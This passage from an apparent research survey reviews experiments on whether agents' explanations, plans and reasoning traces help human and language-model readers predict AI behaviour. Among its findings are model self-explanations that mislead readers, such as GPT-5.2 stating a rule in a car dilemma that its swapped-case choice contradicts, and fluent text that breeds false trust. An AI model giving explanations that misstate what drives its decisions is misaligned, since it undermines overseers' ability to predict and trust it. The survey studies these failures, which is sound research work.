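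The pipeline also leaves out some of the hardest cases, because it explains an action only if the tree chooses the same one as the agent. The tree matched the engineer's action 83 per cent of the time under Search, 96 per cent under Rescue and 100 per cent under Fixed. So about one in six of the Search engineer's moves would get no explanation, and these are presumably the moves that fit the inferred strategy least well. Bottleneck text has no such filter. If a MiniRTS instructor writes "build spearman" and the executor does something else, the test should count a wrong prediction for a reader who trusted the instruction.

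Participants always guessed without text first, so part of their improvement with text could come from considering the same question a second time. This doesn't affect the comparisons between explanations, since participants read all of them before a second guess. The advantage of path text over sample text and template text is therefore better evidence that the content of an explanation matters.

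The explanations also resemble subgoals more than accounts of an agent's reasoning. They often name a destination, and if the agent is still several rooms away, people can work out its next move from the map. An engineer that has just moved east towards rubble two rooms further on will probably move east again. The text may have helped participants mainly by telling them the destination. An agent that wrote down its own destination before moving could provide the same help, as long as it then went there.

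### When the same move fits two strategies

Text should be most useful when the agent's visible behaviour leaves its purpose open. Suppose an engineer walks east from a room, with unexplored rooms in one direction and known rubble in another. The move may fit both Search and Rescue, although the next move will differ. Zhang and colleagues call such moments ambiguous. They report separately how the language model GPT-4 did on these moments, but not how the human participants did.

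GPT-4 received the decision path, samples of the agent's behaviour, or only the current situation. It explained the agent's current move and then predicted the next move from that explanation. The table gives the percentage of next moves it predicted correctly. Each Search and Rescue figure comes from 20 predictions, so one prediction accounts for 5 percentage points.

| Strategy and moment | Decision path | Samples of behaviour | Situation alone |
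|---|---|---|---|
| Search, goal still some moves away | 95 | 60 | 65 |
| Search, current move completes the goal | 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Search, ambiguous | 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Rescue, goal still some moves away | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| Rescue, current move completes the goal | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Fixed | 40 | 65 | 35 |

The two ambiguous rows show why an explanation that fits common sense can mislead. Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent would go straight to rubble and victims. This assumption helped when the agent followed Rescue. When the agent followed Search, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 explanations with the decision path, but in none of the 20 from samples and none of the 20 from the situation alone. Most of its predictions without the path were also wrong.

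In the last column, GPT-4 still wrote an explanation and relied on it, so this is not a true no-text condition. A person who sees only the map might do better than the column suggests, or might make the same assumption as GPT-4. The figures for ambiguous moments don't count as a replication of earlier work, because *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same percentages for how often the explanations identified the strategy, under different names for the strategies.

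The decision path did worst, relative to the alternatives, when a Rescue agent was about to complete its goal. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the path covering only the checks behind the current action. If an explanation mentions only the rubble an engineer is clearing, it contains no information about where the engineer will go next. Subgoals in bottleneck text have the same limitation. Once the spearman appears, "Build spearman" is a poor basis for predicting the next action, even if the executor followed it faithfully.

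With the Fixed strategy, GPT-4's accuracy in predicting the agent's moves was a poor guide to how well it understood the agent's behaviour. Given the decision path, it recognised in 80 per cent of cases that the agent was ignoring victims and rubble, but it predicted only 40 per cent of the next moves, because knowing what the agent ignores doesn't reveal its route. Given samples, it noticed that the agent kept moving north and south and predicted 65 per cent of the next moves, but it never correctly identified the reason for them. Zhang and colleagues describe such predictions as right for the wrong reasons. The predictions would presumably fail if something interrupted the pattern.

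Average accuracy across the seven rows was 73 per cent with the decision path, 56 per cent with samples and 54 per cent with the situation alone. These averages depend on how often each kind of moment occurs, and Zhang and colleagues chose the categories to be informative rather than to match their frequency in play.

### False statements in the explanations

A language model can add false details to an explanation, such as a victim in an empty room. Researchers call this *hallucination*. Decision paths led to far fewer hallucinations than the alternatives did. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between hallucination and prediction accuracy in GPT-4's results.

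False statements had no statistically significant effect on people's predictions either. The presence of a false statement multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 1.03 in the comparison between path text and no text, and by 0.61, 1.57 and 1.26 in the comparisons with sample, template and expert text. These estimates are too imprecise to show that false statements are harmless. The interval around 1.03 runs from about 0.5 to 2.2, and the interval around 0.61 from about 0.2 to 1.7, so false statements could have more than halved the odds without the study detecting it.

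It also matters which detail is false. If an explanation correctly gives the engineer's destination but misplaces the medic, a person can still predict the engineer's next move. A false destination is likely to impair that prediction more. Counting both errors as hallucinations could hide an effect that occurs only with errors about the goal.

Participants did not reliably mark what was false. The odds that a participant reported a hallucination were 1.6 times as high when there was one, with an interval from about 0.3 to 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, but the data are also compatible with a moderate ability to detect them. In the comparison between path text and expert text, participants who believed they had found an error had about one-fifth the odds of predicting correctly. They may have rejected text that would have helped them, or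 the items may have been harder.

Participants also compared explanations side by side and rated which was more helpful. They did not significantly prefer path text to sample text, even though path text made their predictions much more accurate. Some said in interviews that they could see a sample-based explanation didn't match the agent's strategy, but accepted it because it might hold for another agent. Participants clearly preferred path text to template text, and expert text to path text.

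### Learning about an agent in StarCraft II

Zhang and colleagues' participants could see the explanation while predicting. In an earlier experiment, people read explanations first and later predicted without them. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, tested 120 people on an agent that plays StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game of the same general kind as MiniRTS. The agent had learned by reinforcement in a simplified version of the game with four actions and nine variables.

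To produce the explanations, Madumal and colleagues specified by hand which variables influence which others and through which action. For example, building supply depots increases the number of depots, which affects army size, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the army destroys. A program then estimated the strength of each influence from the agent's experience in training.

The explanations answer questions about why the agent took an action or why it didn't take another. For example, a participant might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The program traces the chain of influences from each action to the final goals and compares the actual values with those that would make a barracks the better choice. In this case, the agent has one supply depot, and the program calculates that it should have three before building a barracks. The explanation is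 that the agent is trying to get more supply depots so that it can destroy more units and buildings. When a chain is longer, the program leaves out intermediate links to avoid overwhelming the reader.

The participants, 30 in each of four groups, went through these steps:

1. They learned to recognise the agent's actions from five video clips.
2. They watched five 15-second clips of play. Three of the groups could ask questions and received explanations with a diagram, while the fourth only watched.
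3. They watched eight new 10-second clips and chose what the agent would do next from a short list. They could also answer "I don't know".

A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, for a maximum of 16. The group with causal explanations averaged 10.9 points, and the group that only watched averaged 8.5. The difference of 2.4 points has a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 4.3. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, the group with explanations predicted about 68 per cent of the actions correctly and the other group about 53 per cent, a prediction gain of about 15 percentage points.

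Another group read explanations that only linked an action to a variable it was likely to increase, without the rest of the chain. They averaged 9.0 points, and the difference from watching alone was well within chance. Because this group also had text, a diagram and the chance to ask questions, it serves as a partial control, and its result suggests that the causal explanations helped because of their content and not just because they gave people more to read. People who read a more detailed causal version averaged 10.2 points, which was not clearly different from the average for either the shorter version or watching alone.

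Madumal and colleagues conclude that causal explanations help people better understand the agent's strategy. But the explanations also teach the rules of the game, and no group learned the same facts without reference to the agent, so the gain may come partly from knowing what a sensible player would do. Participants with more StarCraft II experience did not score significantly higher, which is some evidence against this possibility, although the simplified game may have differed too much from the usual one for experience to help.

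Four of the eight clips required a chain of influences that participants had already seen, but with different numbers, and the other four required them to combine parts of several chains. Scores were only slightly lower on the clips that required combining chains, so participants seem to have applied the explanations beyond the cases they had read about. However, those who asked more questions did not predict significantly better.

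The explanations probably contained more information than people could use. Madumal and colleagues wrote an algorithm that predicts the agent's action directly from the estimated influences. It finds the variable furthest from its predicted value and picks the action connected to it. The algorithm was right about 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, though not on the same clips that people saw. In five simpler test environments its best accuracy ranged from 57 to 86 per cent, so a causal model of this kind doesn't always make an agent predictable.

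*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same group, also used a prediction task, but only to get people thinking about the agent. Thirty people watched StarCraft II agents and were given causal explanations, simpler explanations or none. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new situations and explained its behaviour, as they saw it, in their own words. The researchers analysed the participants' 240 explanations rather than their predictions, so the study provides no evidence about which text improves prediction.

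The participants' explanations show what people consider worth mentioning. They mostly referred to a future action that depended on the current one. One participant wrote that the agent needed an army to attack and could get one by training marines. The researchers built this pattern, in which one action makes another possible, into a new kind of explanation. They tested it with 90 people, using a fight, a search-and-rescue task and a joint building task. They report better results than with two earlier kinds of explanation, in an evaluation that included predicting what the agent would do.

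This kind of explanation is closer to bottleneck text that contains a plan, because it describes a later action. The improvement may therefore come partly from telling readers what the agent will do.

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, participants answered a simpler question: whether an agent would go up or down. Guessing would be right about half the time. While the agent learned, separate models learned how each source of reward or penalty drew it towards some places and away from others. A program turned their outputs into an explanation of why the agent went one way and not another. This text again described the agent without directing it. Participants who read these explanations predicted correctly more often than those who read other standard kinds.

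### Rules that change the agent's behaviour

In Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck, which Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2024, the text does affect the agent. The agent alternates between writing a rule about its own behaviour and learning under the influence of that rule:

1. The agent plays a number of episodes with its current policy.
2. A language model receives some of the episodes with the highest rewards and some with the lowest, and writes a rule that captures what the successful ones did differently.
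3. Given the rule and a situation, a language model assigns a probability to each possible action.
4. The agent continues to learn from reward, but with a preference for actions that fit the rule. The cycle then starts again.

Step 2 is called *contrastive* because the rule comes from comparing good and bad episodes. This makes the rule useful for improving the agent, but it limits how much the rule can help someone predict what the agent will do. Suppose an agent in a maze always keeps close to the left-hand wall, both when it succeeds and when it fails. The habit doesn't distinguish good episodes from bad ones, so there is no reason to include it in the rule. A person who reads the rule will not learn about the habit, even though it may determine most of the agent's moves.

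Step 4 modifies Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. In the ordinary method, the agent prefers the action with the highest estimate. Here it prefers the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + λ log p(a | s, L),

where L is the rule and p(a | s, L) is the probability that the language model gives to action a after reading the rule. The number λ sets the weight of the rule. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, the agent moves its estimate for the previous action towards

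r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the preferred action in s′ according to the first formula and γ is a discount on later rewards. The rule thus affects both the choice of actions and what the agent learns about their value.

A small made-up example shows when a person could rely on the rule. Suppose the estimates are 5 for turning left and 6 for turning right, and the language model, having read the rule, gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1. The logarithms are about −0.1 and −2.3. With λ at 0.1, the totals are about 4.99 for left and 5.77 for right, so the agent turns right against the rule. With λ at 1, the totals are about 4.89 and 3.70, and it turns left. The changeover comes at a λ of about 0.46. In general, the agent follows the rule over a competing action if

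λ log(p₁ / p₂) > Q₂ − Q₁,

where 1 is the action that the rule favours and 2 is its competitor.

A reader of the rule can estimate the left-hand side only roughly and usually has no access to the right-hand side. The values of Q are hidden determinants, so the rule is leaky bottleneck text. The reader will predict the agent's actions well where λ is large or the estimated rewards are similar, and less well where experience has given the agent a strong reason to do something else. The language model may also interpret the rule differently from a person. If the rule is "stay near the wall" and there are two walls, the model may favour one while the person expects the other.

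Srivastava and colleagues also gave the rules to people, who performed better with them than without. This shows that the rules are readable and contain useful advice, but not that people can predict the agent. A person can follow a good rule through a maze without knowing whether the agent would take the same route. The advice could be sound even if λ were so small that the agent hardly used it.

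Good performance in a cooperative game is somewhat better evidence that people can predict an agent, because a person may need to anticipate a partner's moves to coordinate with it. But the score also depends on the person's skill at the game and the agent's ability to adapt to them. Testing people's predictions with and without the rule would separate prediction from these other factors, if the test included enough situations in which the estimated rewards favour a different action from the one in the rule.

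## How readers misjudge text that they find clear

Readers can mispredict an agent even when the text is accurate and the agent acts on it, because they still have to interpret the text. They fill gaps in it with what they would do themselves. They assume that one sentence led to another because the connection makes sense to them. They also tend to believe text that reads well. Most experiments on these errors asked people whether an answer or a plan was correct, not what an agent would do next, and someone can be right about one and wrong about the other.

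### Filling gaps with what a sensible person would do

If someone reads "build spearman" and has to predict what the archers will do, they will probably ask what a sensible player would do with them.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, found that people tended to expect an AI to choose as they would. Participants made their own choices in economic problems about risk, delayed rewards, treatment of other people and strategy, and predicted what a generative AI would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's choice. Individual predictions also closely followed the participant's own choices. This is direct evidence about forecasts, but the AI was making economic decisions, not acting on instructions it had written for itself.

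One theory of how an explanation changes such a forecast comes from Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They propose that people start by assuming that an AI will decide as they would, then compare its explanation with the one they would have given. Write x for the situation, c for a possible decision and e for the explanation. The reader's forecast is then

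P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x),

where the sum runs over all the decisions the reader is considering. P(c | x) is the forecast before reading the explanation. The term p(e | c, x) is how likely the *reader* would be to give explanation e for decision c, which may differ from how likely the AI is to give it.

Suppose a reader thinks a sensible player has an 80 per cent chance of pulling the archers back and a 20 per cent chance of attacking. If the agent writes "cavalry is close", and the reader would be equally likely to write this before either move, the forecast doesn't change. If the agent instead writes "now is our chance", and the reader would be six times as likely to write this before attacking as before pulling back, the forecast probability of an attack rises to 60 per cent. But the factor of six comes from how the reader writes. If the agent is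 equally likely to write "now is our chance" before either move, the reader has no good reason to change the forecast.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with an image classifier and 89 images, 59 of which it had misclassified. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given each image, and some also saw a map of the regions that most influenced its decision. The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the participants' answers. People may read an agent's sentences in the same way, but this is a guess because the experiment used highlighted pictures. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives some reason to expect this. It reports an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, and so expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour.

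Filling gaps this way often works because a competent agent mostly does sensible things, but it fails when the agent has an odd habit that the text doesn't mention.

### Mistaking the order of sentences for the order of causes

An agent's running thoughts look like a chain in which each sentence leads to the next. Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. They used language models that reason in writing before answering, and built the questions as follows:

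1. A model solves a grade-school maths problem, and a program splits its reasoning into sentences.
2. The researchers delete one earlier sentence and have the model write a later one, the target, again. They turn off randomness, so any change comes from the deletion.
3. A language model rates how similar the old and new targets are in meaning.
4. Participants see four earlier sentences and pick the one whose deletion substantially changes the target. As a hint, they also see how the target would begin without the right sentence.

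Eighty people answered 50 questions each and were right 29 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The best participant got 48 per cent. Accuracy was 38 per cent on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent on texts by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen figure is below chance, so people probably favoured particular wrong sentences in those texts rather than just guessing. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right on only 40 per cent of those questions (42 per cent in the abstract).

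In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most people chose the sentence that gives the "four times" relation, but the right answer was the sentence that says Seattle has 20 sheep. The model had repeated the "four times" relation just before the target, so deleting its first appearance made little difference. Deleting a logically necessary sentence can have no detectable effect if the same information appears elsewhere, including in the problem itself.

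In another example, the participants' mistake is easier to excuse. After working out the cost of 16 glasses, the model writes a sentence questioning whether the result is right. Participants most often chose a sentence that calculates a discount, but the right answer was the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight to stating the total. The model may have been almost equally likely to check the result or to state it, so that a trivial change was enough to decide which it did. The test counts any substantial change in the target, even if the final answer stays the same. Participants may therefore have understood which steps mattered to the solution better than the 29 per cent suggests, but they still could not tell what the model would write if part of its text were missing.

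This error matters more for counterfactual prediction than for forward prediction. Suppose an agent writes "The door is locked. I have no key. I will go back." A reader can predict the next move from the last sentence, whatever led the agent to write it. To predict what the agent would do if the door were open, the reader needs to know whether the locked door affected its decision to go back.

### Treating fluency as evidence

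Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers or merely persuade them that answers are right. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who knew some science and maths but could rarely solve them. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one type of explanation: the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc argument for the answer, or a dual explanation with arguments for and against it.

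| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and post-hoc explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only the dual explanation helped people tell the difference. The one-sided post-hoc explanation did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly with the trace, the same share as with the dual explanation, and 53.8 per cent when they saw only the answer.

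The dual explanation led to the fewest wrong acceptances, 7 percentage points below the answer-only group. But each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, so the 95 per cent interval for such a difference extends roughly 14 points either way. The dual explanation may well help, but this experiment is too small to show that it works better than the trace.

The participants' ratings of the text are better evidence that people mistake a good impression for a reason to believe. Participants accepted the AI's answer 87 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, and 36 per cent of the time when they didn't. The published percentages imply that answers with "helpful" traces were right about 55 per cent of the time and the others about 44 per cent, so acceptance differed by 51 points but correctness by only about 11. This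 doesn't prove that finding a trace helpful led participants to accept the answer, because they rated the trace after judging the answer and may have called it helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

Participants rated the post-hoc argument helpful in 83 per cent of cases and the trace in 57 per cent. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument afterwards, so the argument did not record how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer. Palod and colleagues speculate that traces persuade people because they resemble how a human expert works through a problem, and suggest that post-hoc arguments persuade because developers train models to write text that satisfies users.

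Layout might help readers check text more carefully. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants. These formats included a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, a list of subproblems, and a reusable template filled in for the problem. GPT-5 wrote all the texts, and the researchers used only problems it answered correctly in every format. They then inserted a single error into some of them.

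To measure structural understanding, the researchers asked participants which step led most directly to the answer and which one introduced an important supporting fact. Because there was no answer key, they measured how much participants agreed, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. Agreement on the main step ranged from 0.11 for the template to 0.37 for a format that shows the majority answer from several chains of thought. Agreement on the supporting step ranged from 0.05 to 0.48. The readers evidently did not share a clear idea of which steps mattered, and Levy and colleagues' results show that they could have agreed and still been wrong.

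People located the inserted error in 95.5 per cent of the plain chains of thought but in only 57.1 per cent of the texts that began with a plan. They also wrongly reported an error in 7.7 per cent of the correct chains and 19.2 per cent of the correct texts with a plan. This second difference could easily be chance, since the percentages are consistent with 2 cases out of 26 and 5 out of 26. The difference in locating errors is less likely to be chance.

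Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred a format that did not help them most. In the overall vote, 13 of 50 participants chose the plan and 11 chose the plain chain. Participants were most willing to rely on the plain chain and found it easiest to understand, so their trust was not badly misplaced. These results are only weak evidence that people prefer the wrong format, but they do show that dividing a text into a plan and its execution can make an error harder to find. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) found that users rated reasoning divided into self-contained steps as more useful and easier to use. Such ratings don't establish that users detect more errors or make better forecasts.

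### Reading and editing an agent's plan

In the studies above, people read text about maths problems, facts and logic puzzles. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) instead gave 248 people an agent that wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. It turned each main step of the plan into one action, such as a bank transfer or a flight booking. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions as they happened, some could do both, and 63 could do neither.

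Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out each plan could produce a correct result. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, and counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. By this measure, participants' trust was calibrated only half the time. The figures imply that, among those who could not edit the plans, an average of 87 per cent trusted the three flawed plans and the same share trusted the three good ones, so their trust was almost unrelated to whether a plan was sound.

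But the participants answered a question about the result, not the quality of the plan. For the 63 people who could not intervene at all, the table compares their answers with what the agent achieved.

| Task | Plan rating | Trusted the plan (%) | Correct result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89 | 0 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79 | 78 |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90 | 44 |
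| Set alarms | 5 | 94 | 95 |
| Book flights | 5 | 87 | 98 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81 | 6 |

Most people who trusted the credit card plan were right that it would work, but the calibration measure counts them as wrong. It counts trust in the Japan trip plan as calibrated, even though the agent nearly always failed because it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a careful reader couldn't have seen this in the plan. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could only carry out one action per step, so it missed one of them. A reader who remembered this limit from the tutorial could have predicted the failure.

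Editing raised the currency plan's average rating from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, and its correct results from none to between 10 and 13 per cent. But it made the three good plans worse. For the alarms, correct results fell from 89–95 per cent to 75–82 per cent. People who could edit plans were no better at judging which ones to trust, and they felt less confident about them. Correcting actions as they happened helped most with the trip to Japan, where correct results rose from 6 to 23 per cent among people who could not edit the plan. Even then, most participants let the wrong itinerary through.

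### When a bad plan still gives a good forecast

A reader can miss an error in a plan and still correctly predict that the agent will follow the plan. If a repair booking contains the wrong date and the agent copies it, a reader who overlooked the mistake will predict the action correctly. A reader who notices the mistake may wrongly expect the agent to notice it too. Low scores for judging whether plans are correct therefore don't imply equally low scores for predicting actions.

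A highly rated plan can also lead to a wrong result, as with the trip to Japan. Of the 717 runs with a plan rated 5 in the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 235 had wrong results. In about half of these, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as an amount or a date. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action. The agent took a different action from the one expected in only about 6 of the failures (2.6 per cent). A reader of a good plan could therefore usually have predicted the type of action, but would have been wrong more often about its details or about whether the agent would produce a valid action.

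The three reading errors probably affect forecasts of action to different degrees. He, Shorrer and Xia measured gap-filling in forecasts, so their result applies most directly. Confusion about causes should mainly affect forecasts about changed situations. Fluent text may mislead people into expecting success or relying on an instruction that the executor ignores, but the fluency experiments tested neither. People can also miss plain falsehoods. Participants in the search-and-rescue study did not reliably mark false statements in the explanations they read.

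### Whether practice helps

Practice alone does not seem to help much. During Levy and colleagues' test, participants, who apparently received no feedback, sped up from about 81 to 43 seconds per question, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Those who already knew this kind of text did no better than the others. In the plan-then-execute study, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the result was correct.

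No published experiment appears to have tested whether practice with feedback corrects these errors. It may help with agents, because readers can check a forecast as soon as the agent acts. A reader who keeps expecting the archers to retreat will soon see them attack. One of He, Demartini and Gadiraju's participants suggested working this way, by testing a plan, observing what happens and revising it.

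Watching the agent helps readers much less when they have to predict what it would have done in a different situation. A reader who sees the agent turn back at a locked door doesn't see what it would have done at an open one. If the reader is wrong about why it turned back, each correct forecast may still make them more confident in that explanation. An experiment could test this by showing the agent's action after each forecast to one group but not to another, then testing both groups on new and altered situations without feedback.

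## Language models used in place of human readers

Most recent prediction tests have no human participants. They use a *stand-in reader*, a language model that makes the predictions in place of a person, because it is cheap and can make many predictions. The 28 people in Hong and Roth's study made 1,400 predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five stand-in readers that each predicted with and without an explanation, for a total of about 1.26 million predictions. A person's earlier predictions may also affect later ones, which can be avoided with a language model by starting a fresh session for each prediction.

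The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The *target model*, whose behaviour the test is about, answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers change the question or pick a similar one.
3. The target model answers the changed question in a separate session.
4. The stand-in reader receives the original question, the target's answer and the changed question, and predicts the target's new answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
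5. The researchers compare the predictions with the target's actual answer. The difference in accuracy is the prediction gain.

Using a language model in place of a human reader measures how well one language model predicts another. It doesn't show whether people would gain as much from the same text, and few studies have tested that.

### Where the method came from

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for using language models in place of human readers. It defines an explanation's counterfactual simulatability as whether people can use it to infer the model's answers to other questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction. The paper's main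 score, precision, is the share of such inferences that match the model's answers. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's inferences with people's and concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable approximation of a human predictor.

They also found no correlation between how convincing people thought an explanation was and how well it supported predictions. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) cites this as evidence that such explanations can mislead.

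Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only with the explanation, so a high score could just mean that the changed questions were easy. Some of their questions also required information that the explanation didn't give. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from their work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

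### The case that explanations help

An older way to test explanations is to plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint discloses this in its explanation. Mayne and colleagues argue this no longer works for the strongest models because they mostly ignore the hints. They propose instead measuring how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions of the model's behaviour. Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the normalised gain described earlier with the ceiling fixed at 100 per cent. A negative value means the explanations misled the reader.

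Most of the questions come from real records of patients, employees and bank customers. A program turns each record into a short description, and the target model answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the patient has heart disease. Mayne and colleagues then pair the record with another that differs in at most two features. Because the second record is also real, this avoids impossible combinations, such as symptoms that no patient could have together.

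Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. If a reader is wrong 30 per cent of the time without the explanation, a gain of 10 points removes a third of the errors. The result also held with different stand-in readers, and when the readers received the target's reasoning trace instead of an explanation written for users. Explanations from the smallest models helped least, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

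NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so someone who believed the explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

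Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five stand-in readers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases for the ten models whose rates they list. Each target model answered each question only once, so random variation in its answers, rather than the explanation, may have caused some of these wrong predictions.

As described earlier, explanations borrowed from other models kept most of the gain. A model's own explanation still did better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is statistically clear but too small to help much with forecasting. If the initial error rate is 30 per cent, it raises accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

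Mayne and colleagues used only language models as readers, though their summary for the online forum LessWrong describes the score as a test of whether explanations "help people predict" a model. Other evidence is needed to show that explanations help people.

### People and language models on the same task

Hong and Roth tested both with questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They changed each question in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the new versions, and the other four followed fixed rules, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. People saw GPT-4's answers to 50 of the original questions and predicted its answers to the new versions.

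People were right 61.4 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. If the answers are independent, the 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from about −3 to +7 points, so the study doesn't establish that explanations helped people. Their average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The stand-in readers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, appear to have gained far more from explanations than people did. Averaged over three target models, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. However, the stand-in models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no. An explanation would therefore raise a stand-in model's score merely by making it willing to guess.

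The table adjusts for this in two ways, using averages of Hong and Roth's published results for GPT-4's explanations. The third column counts half of the questions the model declined as correct. The last column leaves those questions out.

| Predictor | Gain as scored (points) | Gain with coin flips instead of declining | Gain on answered questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30 | 15 | 2 |
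| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 9 | 3 |

The language models' gain is about half as large in the third column. The last column probably understates what they learned, because with the explanations they also attempted questions they had previously declined, which were presumably harder. The third column is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that language models benefit more from the explanations than people do. The figures are approximate because a few published rows contain more correct answers than guesses, which is impossible.

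Language models and people also often made different predictions. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people on 60 per cent of questions without explanations and 59 per cent with them. For GPT-4.1, the published figures average 57 per cent in both conditions, so the stronger model agreed with people no more often. Random guessing would produce agreement about half the time. It would help to know how often two people agree on these questions, but these figures give little reason to assume that Chen and colleagues' result holds for other models and other changes of question.

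People's written reasons suggest that they tended to do well when the explanation contained a rule or fact they could apply directly to the new question, and did badly when it contained a plausible detail that turned out not to matter. Hong and Roth give an example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

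### More fluent text, less prediction

People tend to trust text that reads well. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, tested whether better wording also makes an explanation more useful to a language model standing in for a human reader. Three small language models answered questions about a passage, and the stand-in, GPT-5 mini, predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. For one type of explanation, a program identified which parts of the passage had most influenced the answer. In one version, the program inserted those parts into a stiff template beginning "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another, GPT-4o mini rewrote the program's findings as one fluent sentence.

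The table gives the increase in the percentage of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly. Each range covers the three target models.

| Explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Template naming the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Template naming single words | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

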